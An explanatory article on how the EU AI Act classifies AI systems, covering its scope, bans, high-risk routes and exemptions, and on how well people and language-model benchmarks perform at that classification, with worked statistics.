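# How reliable language models are at classifying AI systems under AI regulation

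## What classifying an AI system under the law involves

Under laws on artificial intelligence (AI), the duties of those who build, sell or use a system depend on its legal category. They have to determine the category, a step known as classification, before they can know which duties apply. Companies now ask for help with this from language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can answer questions in ordinary prose. Researchers have begun to measure how often the answers are right. Most of their evidence concerns the European Union's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages until August 2028.

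The Act distinguishes the provider of a system, who develops it or markets it under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it professionally. According to the European Commission's interpretation in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the provider is responsible for classifying the system. No authority approves the classification in advance, but market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, can review it afterwards and fine a provider who misclassified a system to escape the stricter rules.

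### From scope to the high-risk list

Classification starts with Articles 2 and 3, which define the Act's scope. Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The inference requirement excludes programs that only execute rules written by a programmer, however important their output is. Article 2 applies the Act to providers in any country who put a system on the EU market, and exempts, among others, systems that serve only military purposes or scientific research.

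Most of what follows depends on the system's intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends, as described in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Classification is therefore based more on documents than on the software itself. This suits language models, but a model's classification can be no better than the description it is given. If a provider's materials present a system as suitable for any use and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. Forbidding them in the terms of service does not help if the marketing promotes them. A company that bought a tool that was not high-risk can also become its provider, with a provider's duties, by changing its intended purpose to a high-risk one.

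The next step is to check the system against Article 5, which lists the banned practices. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview page for the public, counts nine, including social scoring, untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers systems that generate sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. If a system is banned, there is no need to ask whether it is also high-risk. A system that falls under an exception to a ban is usually high-risk. For example, emotion recognition at work is banned, but it is lawful and high-risk when an employer uses it for medical or safety reasons.

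An AI system that Article 5 does not ban can be high-risk in either of two ways. The first, under Article 6(1), has two conditions, according to the European Commission's *Article 6* page. The system must be a product covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I, which apply to products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, or a safety component of such a product. The product law must also require a third party to assess that product before it goes on sale.

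The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed this route in July 2026. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. Under this wording, software that shortens the wait for a lift is excluded unless a fault in it could hurt someone. Under Article 6(1c), third-party assessments that a product needs only for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference, do not count.

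The amendment also moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, so most of the Act no longer applies directly to AI in machines. Equivalent requirements are due under the machinery regulation by August 2028. Copies of the Act from before July 2026 lack these changes, and a tool that uses one will apply the old rule.

The second route, Article 6(2), relies on Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the listed uses count. The list is exhaustive, though the Commission can amend it.

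Many of these cases depend on small facts. In the European Commission's examples, software that rates the creditworthiness of individual people is on the list, but software that rates companies from their balance sheets is not. A border gate that compares a traveller's face with the photo in the passport chip is not listed, because it only verifies identity. If the gate also searches a criminal database for the face, it is listed, because it performs remote biometric identification.

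According to the Commission, having a human in the loop does not affect whether a system falls under Annex III, because human involvement does not change what the system is for. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

### The Article 6(3) exemption

A system on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk category through Article 6(3), which the Commission calls the filter. The exemption is not available to systems that are high-risk through the product route. It covers systems that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", and it applies where the system meets any one of four conditions:

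- **(a) It performs a narrow procedural task.** Sorting school applications by the grade applied for can qualify, and so can converting files, changing the format of data or spotting duplicates. Giving the data a score or a rank does not, and neither does labelling documents "useful" or "less useful".
- **(b) It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete.** Software may flag errors in a finished text or decision. If it proposes a substantially different result, it has stopped improving and started replacing.
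- **(c) It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them.** The standard example is a check for anomalies in a teacher's grading. The human assessment must come first, and the system must not replace or influence it without proper human review.
- **(d) It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.** Indexing and searching files count. So does pointing a benefits officer to the relevant legal provisions. Recommending an outcome in the officer's case does not.

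The examples come from the European Commission's draft, which is unclear about how the conditions relate to the general test. The Commission writes that meeting one condition is enough, and that a provider does not have to assess separately whether the system is risky. It also writes that the conditions must be read narrowly, in light of the words about material influence, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. A provider whose tool performs a modest procedural task but has a real effect on outcomes can therefore find support for treating it as either exempt or high-risk. Lawyers at Osborne Clarke, in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), warned clients that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

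A system on the Annex III list that profiles natural persons is always high-risk, even if it meets one or more of the four conditions for exemption. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. An AI system always involves automated processing, but deciding whether it evaluates personal aspects takes judgement. The Commission notes that sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve any prediction or assessment of them. In one of the Commission's examples, a system looks for deviations from a firm's past hiring decisions, which fits condition (c) well, but the system is not exempt because it also profiles the firm's recruiters by evaluating their personal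 characteristics.

Human involvement is irrelevant in the previous step. It can matter here, but only as evidence that the system's own task is procedural, preparatory or limited to improving finished work. A provider cannot qualify for the exemption by adding a human reviewer to a system that evaluates people.

Classification also depends on what counts as one system. When several AI systems together influence a decision about an individual, the Commission treats them as a single system, and a module that would be exempt on its own loses its exemption. It applies the same principle to AI agents that act in linked steps. A procedural function stays exempt if it is genuinely separable and contributes nothing to the evaluation of the case.

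A provider who relies on Article 6(3) must write down the reasoning before the system goes on the market. The Commission expects the provider to state the system's intended purpose, why Annex III covers it, which condition applies and why, and why the system does no profiling. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form but kept the duty. Neither the documentation nor the registration duty applies to a system that was never on the Annex III list. A provider who is told only that a system is "not high-risk" therefore cannot tell whether it has these duties.

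### Transparency duties and the four-level pyramid

Article 50 comes last and requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless that is obvious, and to put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video. BSI's *EU AI Act Article 50 Transparency Obligations* (2026) lists separate duties for deployers, covering deepfakes, AI-generated content on matters of public interest, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, with a grace period on marking until 2 December for generators already on the market.

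These duties apply whatever the system's risk class, according to *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, Eduverse's annotated copy of the article. The most familiar picture of the Act, the pyramid on the European Commission's overview page, does not fit this rule well. It has four levels: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk. The top two correspond to Articles 5 and 6, but "limited risk" and "minimal risk" are not legally defined terms. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, notes that "limited risk" was already in use when the Commission proposed the law in 2021. People generally use "limited" for systems with Article 50 duties and "minimal" for the rest.

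Under the law, a system can belong to more than one level of the pyramid, though the pyramid suggests otherwise. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants and scores their answers is both high-risk and subject to Article 50. A test in which a model must pick one of the four levels is simpler than the law, and may mark a legally sound answer about such a chatbot as wrong.

### Two hiring tools, step by step

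Two similar recruitment systems can fall into different categories. For example, one tool might rank job applicants, while another only puts their CVs into a common format. The European Commission's *Employment* page, part of the browsable version of the draft guidelines, includes a similar example for each.

| Step | Tool that ranks applicants | Tool that reformats CVs |
|---|---|---|
| AI system within scope? | Yes: it infers scores from CVs and job descriptions | Yes if it uses a trained model; no if it only follows a programmer's rules |
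| Banned by Article 5? | No, unless it also reads applicants' emotions from video | No |
| High-risk through a product? | No: hiring software is not an Annex I product | No |
| Listed use in Annex III? | Yes: recruitment and selection, point 4(a) | Yes: the same point |
| Exemption condition met? | No | Yes: narrow procedural task |
| Profiling? | Very probably | No, so long as it evaluates nobody |
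| Article 50 duties? | If it chats with applicants or generates text for them | Usually none |
| Result | High-risk | Not high-risk, but the provider documents and registers it |

The ranking tool in the Commission's example compares CVs, skills and past placements with a job description and returns scores, categories such as "high fit", or a list of the top five candidates. Recruiters may overrule it, but the Commission still calls it high-risk because the scores are a primary input to the decision. None of the four conditions applies. Ranking is not a procedural task under (a). No human has yet assessed the applicants, which rules out (b) and (c). The output evaluates particular people, which (d) does not allow. Even if a condition did apply, the tool would very probably still be high-risk because of profiling, since it processes personal data to judge how well someone would do a job.

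The CV tool handles the same personal data for the same employer. It extracts the information in each CV and files it in a database that recruiters can search. The Commission exempts the tool as a narrow procedural task, but the page cites Article 6(3)(d), the preparatory-task condition, although "narrow procedural task" is the wording of 6(3)(a). Both conditions may well hold, because the Commission accepts elsewhere in the draft that a procedural task performed before an assessment can satisfy both. But anyone who builds an answer key from the official examples will copy the mismatch, and a model that correctly answers 6(3)(a) would then lose a mark.

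A small change could make the CV tool high-risk. If its search function begins to order candidates by suitability, the tool is high-risk because it ranks people. If the vendor sells it as the first stage of a package whose second stage ranks candidates, and the two stages work together to produce the shortlist, the package is one high-risk system.

An AI system's classification depends on who uses it as well as what it does. Software that an employment agency uses to match jobseekers with vacancies is high-risk, but software that a jobseeker uses to rank the same vacancies is outside Annex III if only the jobseeker sees the results. Descriptions of the two could use nearly all the same words, so the pair is a good test for a language model.

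### The state of the law in December 2026

The high-risk rules do not yet apply. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 for systems that are high-risk through a product. The European Parliament and Council moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 in an amendment dated 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July. They said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's research service reported that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published a first harmonised standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. The rest were still in development then.

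Classification also involves dates, because the high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market before the rules start to apply only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

Article 6(5) required the Commission to publish guidelines on applying these rules, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. The Commission published a draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reported that the Commission intended to adopt the final text by the end of 2026. A search in early December found only the draft. The final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

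The guidelines will still carry weight with the authorities that enforce the Act. For now, they are also the best standard for checking a model's answer in a hard case. The high-risk rules do not yet apply, so there is no enforcement practice to check the answer against. When a study reports that a model classified a system "correctly", this means that the model agreed with the text of the law or with somebody's reading of it.

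### Three tasks and the numbers that score them

Studies of language models and AI regulation test three different things, and it is easy to run them together.

Classifying an AI system means assigning it a legal category based on a description of it. The model has to apply rules to facts in sequence, and an early mistake can make every later step wrong. If a model gets each of six steps right 95% of the time, the errors are independent, and any error makes the final category wrong, it classifies the system correctly about 74% of the time (0.95 to the sixth power).

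Compliance assessment comes after classification. For example, once a system is classified as high-risk, a language model may read its documentation to judge whether the provider has met the duties in Articles 9 to 15, such as those on risk management, data quality and human oversight. The answers are often matters of degree, and the documentation may not match what the system does. Compliance assessment also differs from conformity assessment, the formal procedure by which a provider shows that a high-risk system meets the Act before it is sold or used.

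The third task is answering questions about the law, such as when the rules for Annex III systems apply or who must label a deepfake. A model can often do this by recalling or looking up a passage, so good results are weak evidence that it can do the other two tasks. For example, a model may recite all four exemption conditions and still misjudge whether a given CV tool meets one.

A language model produces text by giving each possible next word a probability. After "the rules for Annex III systems apply from", a model trained mostly on older texts might give August 2026 a probability of 0.7 and December 2027 a probability of 0.1, and so state an outdated date. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program first fetches relevant passages, perhaps the five best matches from an Act of more than 113 articles, and adds them to the question. The answer then depends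 less on what the model learned in training and more on whether the program fetched the right passages from a current copy of the Act.

The basic measures of classification are precision and recall. Suppose a test contains 100 systems, of which 20 are high-risk. A model flags 16 as high-risk, 12 of them correctly.

- Precision is the share of the model's positive verdicts that are right: 12 of 16, or 0.75.
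- Recall is the share of the true cases that it finds: 12 of 20, or 0.60.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67.

Accuracy would overstate how well this model performs. It classifies 88 of 100 systems correctly, but a model that never flagged anything would get 80 right. Low precision and low recall also harm different people. A false alarm makes a provider spend money on duties it does not have. A missed high-risk system goes to market without the safeguards the law requires, and later checks may never catch the mistake, because nobody assesses compliance with duties they think do not apply. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight by convention, with no basis in the Act.

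Compliance ratings need a different measure, because the model and the expert each score systems on a scale. Rank correlation measures how far they agree on the order, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Spearman's version is 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of systems and d is the difference between the two ranks of each system. If the model and the expert rank five systems in the same order except for swapping the last two, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 0.9. Rank correlation ignores the level of the scores, so a model that rates every system two points too leniently can have a correlation of 1 and still pass systems that the expert would fail.

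## How well people classify AI systems

People also misclassify AI systems, so a model's error rate is hard to interpret without a human error rate for comparison. The evidence on people is limited. One small experiment measured accuracy, a larger study recorded where practitioners had difficulty, and two German teams labelled several hundred systems by hand. None of them gave the same systems to a language model, and only one used the final text of the AI Act.

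### An accuracy test with sixteen people

Hanif, Constantino and colleagues at Delft University of Technology tested whether a decision tree helps people classify AI systems (*Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, 2024). The tree has 20 questions, and a user answers at most 12 to reach one of the pyramid's four levels. The team built it from the 2021 draft of the Act, with help from two legal experts.

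Hanif and colleagues recruited 16 people who worked in AI-related fields, seven with a legal background and nine without. Each person classified four systems from one-sentence descriptions, using the relevant articles and annexes of the draft, and then four other systems with the tree. Half of the eight systems were "obvious" because the draft covers them: a spam filter, a chatbot, emotion recognition for patients, and biometric identification of political protesters. The other half came from publications that describe them as hard to classify. They reported accuracy only for the obvious half, where they trusted the answer key.

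| Measure | Without the tree | With the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on obvious systems, legal background | 71.4% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy on obvious systems, no legal background | 61.1% | 66.7% |
| Agreement on obvious systems, everyone | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Agreement on hard systems, everyone | 0.23 | 0.09 |

The gains in accuracy are too small to be evidence that the tree works. In each half of the test, the legal group gave only 14 verdicts on obvious systems, and the others gave 18. With the tree, the legal group went from 10 correct answers to 11, and the others from 11 to 12. Everyone also used the tree second, after some practice, and the team acknowledged in *Tough Decisions?* (2023), its first report of the experiment, that the order could have affected the results.

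The figures without the tree are more useful for comparison. People who worked with AI and had the legal text available classified 21 of 32 easy cases correctly, or about two thirds. Guessing among four levels would get a quarter right. But the legal group's 10 correct answers out of 14 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 45% to 88%, even if the answers were independent.

The agreement figures are values of Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree no more than by chance, and negative when they disagree systematically. By convention, researchers draw tentative conclusions only above 0.67. Every value in this experiment was lower, even among the lawyers, who reached 0.51 on the obvious systems without the tree and 0.43 with it. The tree lowered agreement on the hard systems in both groups.

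The tree may have caused some of the errors. Its first question, whether a system could cause significant harm to fundamental rights and Union values, requires a value judgement, whereas the Act bans a list of specific practices. Nearly half of those who used the tree on the system that recognises patients' emotions saw no significant breach of rights and called it limited risk, but the answer key classified it as high-risk. Another system measured truck drivers' fatigue and played a sound to keep them driving. Some participants thought it violated human dignity and was banned, while others thought it benefited drivers and was high-risk. Several participants with a background in ethics tended to classify everything as prohibited.

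Participants also asked for more information about each system's purpose, data and output, because the one-sentence descriptions had left them to make assumptions. A language model given the same description also has to make assumptions.

### What practitioners find difficult

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied people applying the final Act before its 2026 amendment. They built a web tool that leads users through the classification steps, from scope to transparency duties. Two legal experts checked its logic. Unlike the risk pyramid, the tool can place a system out of scope, or give it both high-risk and transparency duties.

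All the participants worked for one global company with more than 100,000 employees. First, 11 practitioners classified their own projects, such as software that spots fights in video from train carriages, while at least two researchers watched by screen share. Another 67 people then used the tool alone after a short tutorial. The tool logged how long they spent on each question and which help they opened. They filled in a questionnaire afterwards.

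The observed group had trouble with basic definitions, including whether their own software was an "AI system". The term "safety component" was particularly difficult. The Act defines it differently from some of the product laws it refers to, including the machinery regulation, so an engineer who knows the other definition can apply it by mistake. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines now make clear that only the Act's own definition counts, but people must still decide whether a particular system meets it.

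When considering the banned practices, several participants thought about how someone might misuse their system rather than its intended use, and often misclassified it as a result. Schnitzer and colleagues attribute this to the wording of Article 5, which describes actions and outcomes more than types of system. Participants were more confident when their system had a clear purpose, and struggled when it had many functions or was still in development.

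People working alone found the product route hardest. They had to know which of 20 sets of product legislation covers a system and whether that legislation requires a third-party assessment. Of the 67 participants, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine named the product route. The 2026 amendment has since added conditions to this step.

Participants opened definitions and worked examples more than any other kind of help, and links to the text of the law helped them least. Only six of the 67 participants clicked for an expert's contact details, although expert access got the highest rating in the questionnaire. Schnitzer and colleagues infer that an expert is very valuable to people who need one and irrelevant to the rest. The click data cannot show how many people needed an expert without realising it.

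The study recorded participants' behaviour and their reported difficulty and confidence, but it did not measure accuracy. The researchers saw misclassifications in the observed sessions but did not report how many. Half of those who answered a follow-up question felt confident using the tool without assistance, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, because the researchers also found that people who were unsure of an answer might carry on with a wrong one. The paper's conclusion that the help features supported "more consistent classification outcomes" therefore goes beyond its data.

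Schnitzer and colleagues are cautious about self-service classification. Some systems are easy to classify, but accurate classification generally takes legal, technical and domain knowledge that a small company may not have. They recommend plain-language definitions, access to experts and an official catalogue of classified examples. The Commission's draft guidelines now include many such examples, but they came out after the study, so participants could not use them.

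### How many systems are unclear

People discussing how ambiguous the Act is often cite a figure of 40%, which comes from *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (Liebl and Klein, 2023), a study for appliedAI, a Munich initiative that promotes the use of AI in business. appliedAI classified 106 systems itself, under the drafts then in negotiation, rather than surveying companies. The systems came from a public library of examples and were spread over ten business functions.

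It found 19 high-risk systems (18%), 44 low-risk ones (42%), 42 unclear ones (40%) and one that might be banned. The high-risk share could be anywhere from 18% to 58%, depending on how the unclear cases turned out. Unclear cases were more common in some areas than in others. They made up seven of the ten accounting and finance systems, while nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk.

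Hanif and colleagues cite the appliedAI study as showing that about 40% of corporate AI systems may be ambiguous. The sample cannot support that claim, because appliedAI picked the examples at random from public sources and states that it does not know whether they represent AI in European companies. It also attributes some of the unclear classifications to descriptions that lacked detail.

Other verdicts were unclear for legal reasons, and more detail would not have settled them. In one case, trackside cameras photograph passing freight trains, and software checks the images for damage. The software is not part of the train, so on a narrow reading it is not a safety component, but the consequences could be serious if it misses a crack. Liebl and Klein also asked whether a system with a safety function still counts as a safety component when a backup would prevent harm if it failed. In the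 employment category, they could not tell when a suggestion to a worker, such as a route for a truck driver, becomes the allocation of a "task".

appliedAI learned from discussions with the European institutions that most of the unclear cases could fall into the lower-risk category. The people drafting the law may find a case fairly simple even when a company finds it unclear.

The share of systems classified as "unclear" also depends on who classifies them. Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, classified German AI systems under the 2021 draft with experts in computer science and law. They put about 30% in the regulated categories and often found it unclear whether some provisions applied. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) combines 535 of these systems with appliedAI's original 106, and about one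 in ten of the total is unclear. If appliedAI's 42 unclear cases carried over unchanged, Hauer's team classified only about 4% of its systems as unclear, compared with appliedAI's 40%. The comparison is rough because the teams classified different systems, but the gap is a reason not to treat either percentage as a measure of how unclear the law is.

All these classifications also predate the Article 6(3) exemption. The exemption may have moved some systems out of the high-risk category, but people can disagree about whether it applies to a given system.

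### Why competent readers disagree

Part of the problem is that the Act explicitly defines only one of its risk levels, high risk, as Gasiola (2025) points out in *Rebuilding the pyramid*. Article 5 bans certain practices without naming a risk level. Gasiola also puts systems exempted under Article 6(3) on their own level, between high and minimal risk, because some duties still apply to them.

The categories also overlap. In a 2022 study of facial processing, cited by Schnitzer and colleagues, Hupont and colleagues found uses that they could not assign unambiguously to one category. The exceptions to the bans work in two ways, according to Gasiola. Some permit a dangerous practice because its benefits outweigh the danger, as with emotion recognition at work for medical reasons, and such a system is classified as high-risk without further steps. Others only mark where a ban ends. For example,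 the Act bans predicting crimes solely from profiling or personality traits, so a system that uses other evidence is not banned, but a provider must still work through the remaining steps to classify it.

Many of the criteria are abstract. For example, Article 5 bans certain systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities if the systems cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Gasiola argues that the provider can only judge such terms case by case. Before that, someone has to define the system being classified. Companies often struggle to say where one AI system ends and another begins, and who is responsible for classifying it, according to the appliedAI Institute's *The hidden first step of AI Act compliance*.

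Specialists even disagree about how the exemption works. Gasiola treats the four conditions in Article 6(3) as examples of situations where the risk may be insignificant, and expects the provider to assess the actual risk. The Commission's draft requires no such assessment once a tool meets one condition. A provider whose tool seems harmless but meets none of the four conditions could therefore argue for exemption under Gasiola's reading but not under the Commission's.

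If the actual risk matters, there is no official way to calculate it. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, found no method for calculating risk in the Act's impact assessment or in the Commission's guidelines up to 2025. They argue that different readings of "probability", "severity" and especially "combination" can lead to different outcomes.

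Suppose tool A causes a minor harm, with a severity of 1, in one decision out of 100. Tool B causes a grave harm, with a severity of 100, in one decision out of 10,000. Multiplying probability by severity gives 0.01 for both. Gasiola and colleagues favour a method that considers severity first, which would rank B as the greater risk. The probability also depends on how many decisions are counted. Tool B's chance of causing at least one grave harm is 0.01% for a single decision, but about 63% over 10,000 independent decisions (1 − 0.9999^10,000). The law does not specify which of these figures to use.

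Gasiola and colleagues warn that providers who can choose the method for assessing risk may engage in "risk hacking", picking one that gives their system a lower classification. A language model that relies on a provider's own risk figures would repeat the lower classification.

### Marking a model against one reader

These disagreements limit what a test score can mean. Suppose one lawyer writes the answer key for a test of 100 systems. Competent readers agree on 60 of them and split evenly between two categories on the other 40. A second, equally competent lawyer would match the key on all 60 clear cases and about half of the rest, for a score of about 80%. A model that scored 95% would be better than the second lawyer at predicting the first lawyer's opinions, but it would not necessarily know more law.

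The total also doesn't show which cases a model got wrong. A model could score 80% the way the second lawyer did, or it could match the first lawyer on every disputed case and misclassify 20 clear ones. The first kind of model is much safer to use. A test can distinguish the two only if several people label each system independently and the researchers report results for clear and disputed cases separately.

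People also disagree on related tasks. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted 87 of the Act's requirements into three types. Their agreement was 0.69 on Fleiss' kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. They agreed most on documentation duties and least on requirements that called for judgement about AI-specific risks. The legal experts who rated compliance for the benchmark AIReg-Bench also disagreed with one another.

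Answer keys can even conflict, so a model that used "limited risk" without comment could be right in one test and lose a mark in another. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) has models classify systems as prohibited, high-risk, limited or minimal, and uses "limited" for systems in or near critical domains. That is closer to Gasiola's level for exempted systems than to the usual meaning, a system with transparency duties. In a contest described in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), contestants who used "limited risk" were expected to add that it is not a legal definition.

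## Tests whose answers are derived from the Act's rules

Researchers can cheaply build a test of hundreds or thousands of cases without paying lawyers to label each one. They choose a legal category, have a language model write a description of a system that belongs in it, and record that category as the correct answer. The answers are right only if the researchers stated the rules correctly and the model followed them.

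### The AI Act Evaluation Benchmark

Athanasios Davvetas and colleagues at Demokritos, a Greek research centre, built the *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* this way in March 2026. They read the Act and drew two flowcharts of questions, one for the bans in Article 5 and one for the high-risk rules in Article 6 and Annex III. They then prompted gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to act as a legal analyst and write varied scenarios, using a separate prompt for each of the pyramid's four levels. Each banned system had to violate Article 5 clearly and fall outside its exceptions.

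The model produced 339 scenarios, of which 70 are prohibited, 86 high-risk, 84 limited-risk and 99 minimal-risk. Each describes the company's role, the system's type and intended use, its input data and its domain. The dataset also includes tasks on finding the relevant articles, listing obligations and answering questions about the Act, but the team published scores only for classification.

Those scores come from a single RAG system, which Davvetas and colleagues present more as a demonstration than a full evaluation. It used mistral-small3.2, a mid-sized open model from Mistral. For each scenario, the system rewrote the question, retrieved the articles that best matched it and passed them to the model, which had to name one level.

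| Category | Scenarios | Precision | Recall | F1 | Found | Missed | Wrongly given this label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 62 | 8 | 10 |
| High-risk | 86 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 76 | 10 | 17 |
| Limited | 84 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 74 | 10 | 70 |
| Minimal | 99 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 29 | 70 | 1 |

The paper gives only the rates, so the last three columns are approximate reconstructions. A recall of 0.88 means that about 76 of the 86 high-risk scenarios were identified. With a precision of 0.82, those 76 correct verdicts imply about 93 high-risk verdicts in total, of which about 17 were false alarms. About 241 of all 339 verdicts (71%) were right.

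The paper does not show which categories the system confused, so it is hard to tell how serious its errors on the ten missed high-risk systems are. A provider who believed a verdict of "limited" would skip the high-risk duties, while one who believed a verdict of "prohibited" would abandon a lawful product.

Most of the errors were labels that were too strict. About 70 of the 99 minimal-risk systems got a higher label. The tested system also gave 70 false "limited" verdicts. At most 18 of these could have been for prohibited or high-risk scenarios, because it missed only 18 of those, so at least 52 must have been for minimal-risk systems.

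Retrieval may be part of the cause. Gasiola and colleagues point out that minimal risk is a residual category, made up of the systems the other rules don't cover. No article lists minimal-risk systems, so a search for relevant articles mostly returns rules for stricter categories.

The instructions may also have contributed. Davvetas and colleagues asked the model to consider privacy, potential misuse and civil liberties, and almost any system raises some concern about one of these. They also asked for a detailed rationale but then told the model to answer in a single word, so it could not write out its reasoning first. The same model might have given quite different results with a different prompt.

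### How the share of high-risk systems changes the result

About a quarter of the benchmark's scenarios are high-risk. If a smaller share of a company's real systems are high-risk, a larger share of the model's high-risk verdicts will be false alarms, even if the model is just as good.

Let p be the share of systems that are high-risk, r the recall, and f the share of other systems that the model wrongly flags as high-risk. Precision is then rp ÷ (rp + f(1 − p)). In the benchmark, r is 0.88 and f is about 0.0657, calculated from the published rates. The table applies these two figures to 1,000 systems.

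| High-risk systems in 1,000 | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | High-risk verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 254 (the benchmark's share) | 223 | 31 | 49 | 82% |
| 180 | 158 | 22 | 54 | 75% |
| 100 | 88 | 12 | 59 | 60% |
| 50 | 44 | 6 | 62 | 41% |

If 100 of 1,000 systems were high-risk, the model would correctly flag about 88 of them, miss 12 and wrongly flag 59 others. This 10% share is an assumption. The row for 180 high-risk systems uses the 18% share from appliedAI's sample, which is unrepresentative.

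A verdict of "not high-risk" becomes more reliable as the share of high-risk systems falls. If 10% of systems are high-risk, about 12 of 853 such verdicts would be wrong, or 1.4%, compared with about 4% in the benchmark. But a lawyer who reviewed only the 147 flagged systems would not see the 12 that were missed.

The number of misses is also uncertain because the test has only 86 high-risk scenarios. The true recall could be between about 80% and 94%, or 6 to 20 misses per 100 high-risk systems. Even this range assumes that real systems are as easy to classify as the benchmark's scenarios. The false alarm rate might also differ in practice, because 70 of the 253 scenarios that were not high-risk describe banned systems, and few companies are likely to have many of those.

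### What the benchmark's labels are worth

The benchmark's scenarios are probably easier to classify than real cases. One scenario, which the paper prints in full, describes a "hidden-audio influence platform" that nudges shoppers to buy high-margin products "without their conscious awareness" and lists its system type as "subconscious influence engine". Article 5 bans techniques that work beyond a person's consciousness, so a model could classify this system by matching words. A company selling such a product would more likely call it in-store audio marketing.

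The team meant the scenarios to be clear, but some were borderline. The paper gives no separate score for systems that Article 6(3) exempts, such as the tool that reformats CVs.

Davvetas and colleagues based the benchmark's "limited" category on Article 50 and Article 10. This is a legal problem because Article 10 sets data governance duties for high-risk systems.

The team's description of the classification task defines "limited" differently, by closeness to critical domains. The query printed in the paper names the four levels without defining them, so the model had to infer what "limited" meant. The low scores for limited and minimal systems may therefore be due to the answer key as much as to the model.

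Each scenario also has only one correct level, although a system can be subject to both high-risk and transparency duties. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) says that both apply to emotion recognition.

The lists of related articles contain doubtful entries too. The list for the hidden-audio platform includes Articles 10, 16 and 27, which set duties for high-risk systems, although the Act bans selling the platform. Davvetas and colleagues checked the scenarios themselves and write that legal experts still need to validate them.

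A high score on this benchmark can therefore show that a model recognises a banned or high-risk system when the description uses the Act's own terms. This is a useful minimum, since a model without this ability would be unsafe to rely on. But the score does not measure whether the model would detect that a product sold as a "talent insights dashboard" ranks job applicants.

### PrivaCI-Bench

*PrivaCI-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its answer key from an online questionnaire, the EU AI Act Compliance Checker. Users answer questions on matters such as the organisation's role and whether the system performs a banned practice, and each chain of answers leads to a result. The team, mostly at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, collected 3,000 possible chains and had GPT-4o write a short story to fit each one. Under the checker's rules, 1,029 cases were permitted, 971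 were prohibited and 1,000 were outside the Act's scope.

A non-profit organisation runs the checker that Li and colleagues call official, according to *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026). The European Commission has a separate checker.

"Permitted" covers every lawful system within the Act's scope, from a spam filter to a high-risk hiring tool, so the test does not measure whether a model can identify high-risk systems. Identifying them is the main difficulty for most providers.

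Some stories also do not support their labels. In the chain behind the paper's printed example, the system performs biometric categorisation and social scoring, so the label is "prohibited". GPT-4o's story describes "EmotionSense", which recognises emotions and performs real-time remote biometrics for customer service, security and healthcare. The story does not mention social scoring. The Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and schools, and real-time biometric identification only when police use it in public spaces. A lawyer who read only the story would probably call EmotionSense high-risk, which this test counts as "permitted", and would be marked wrong.

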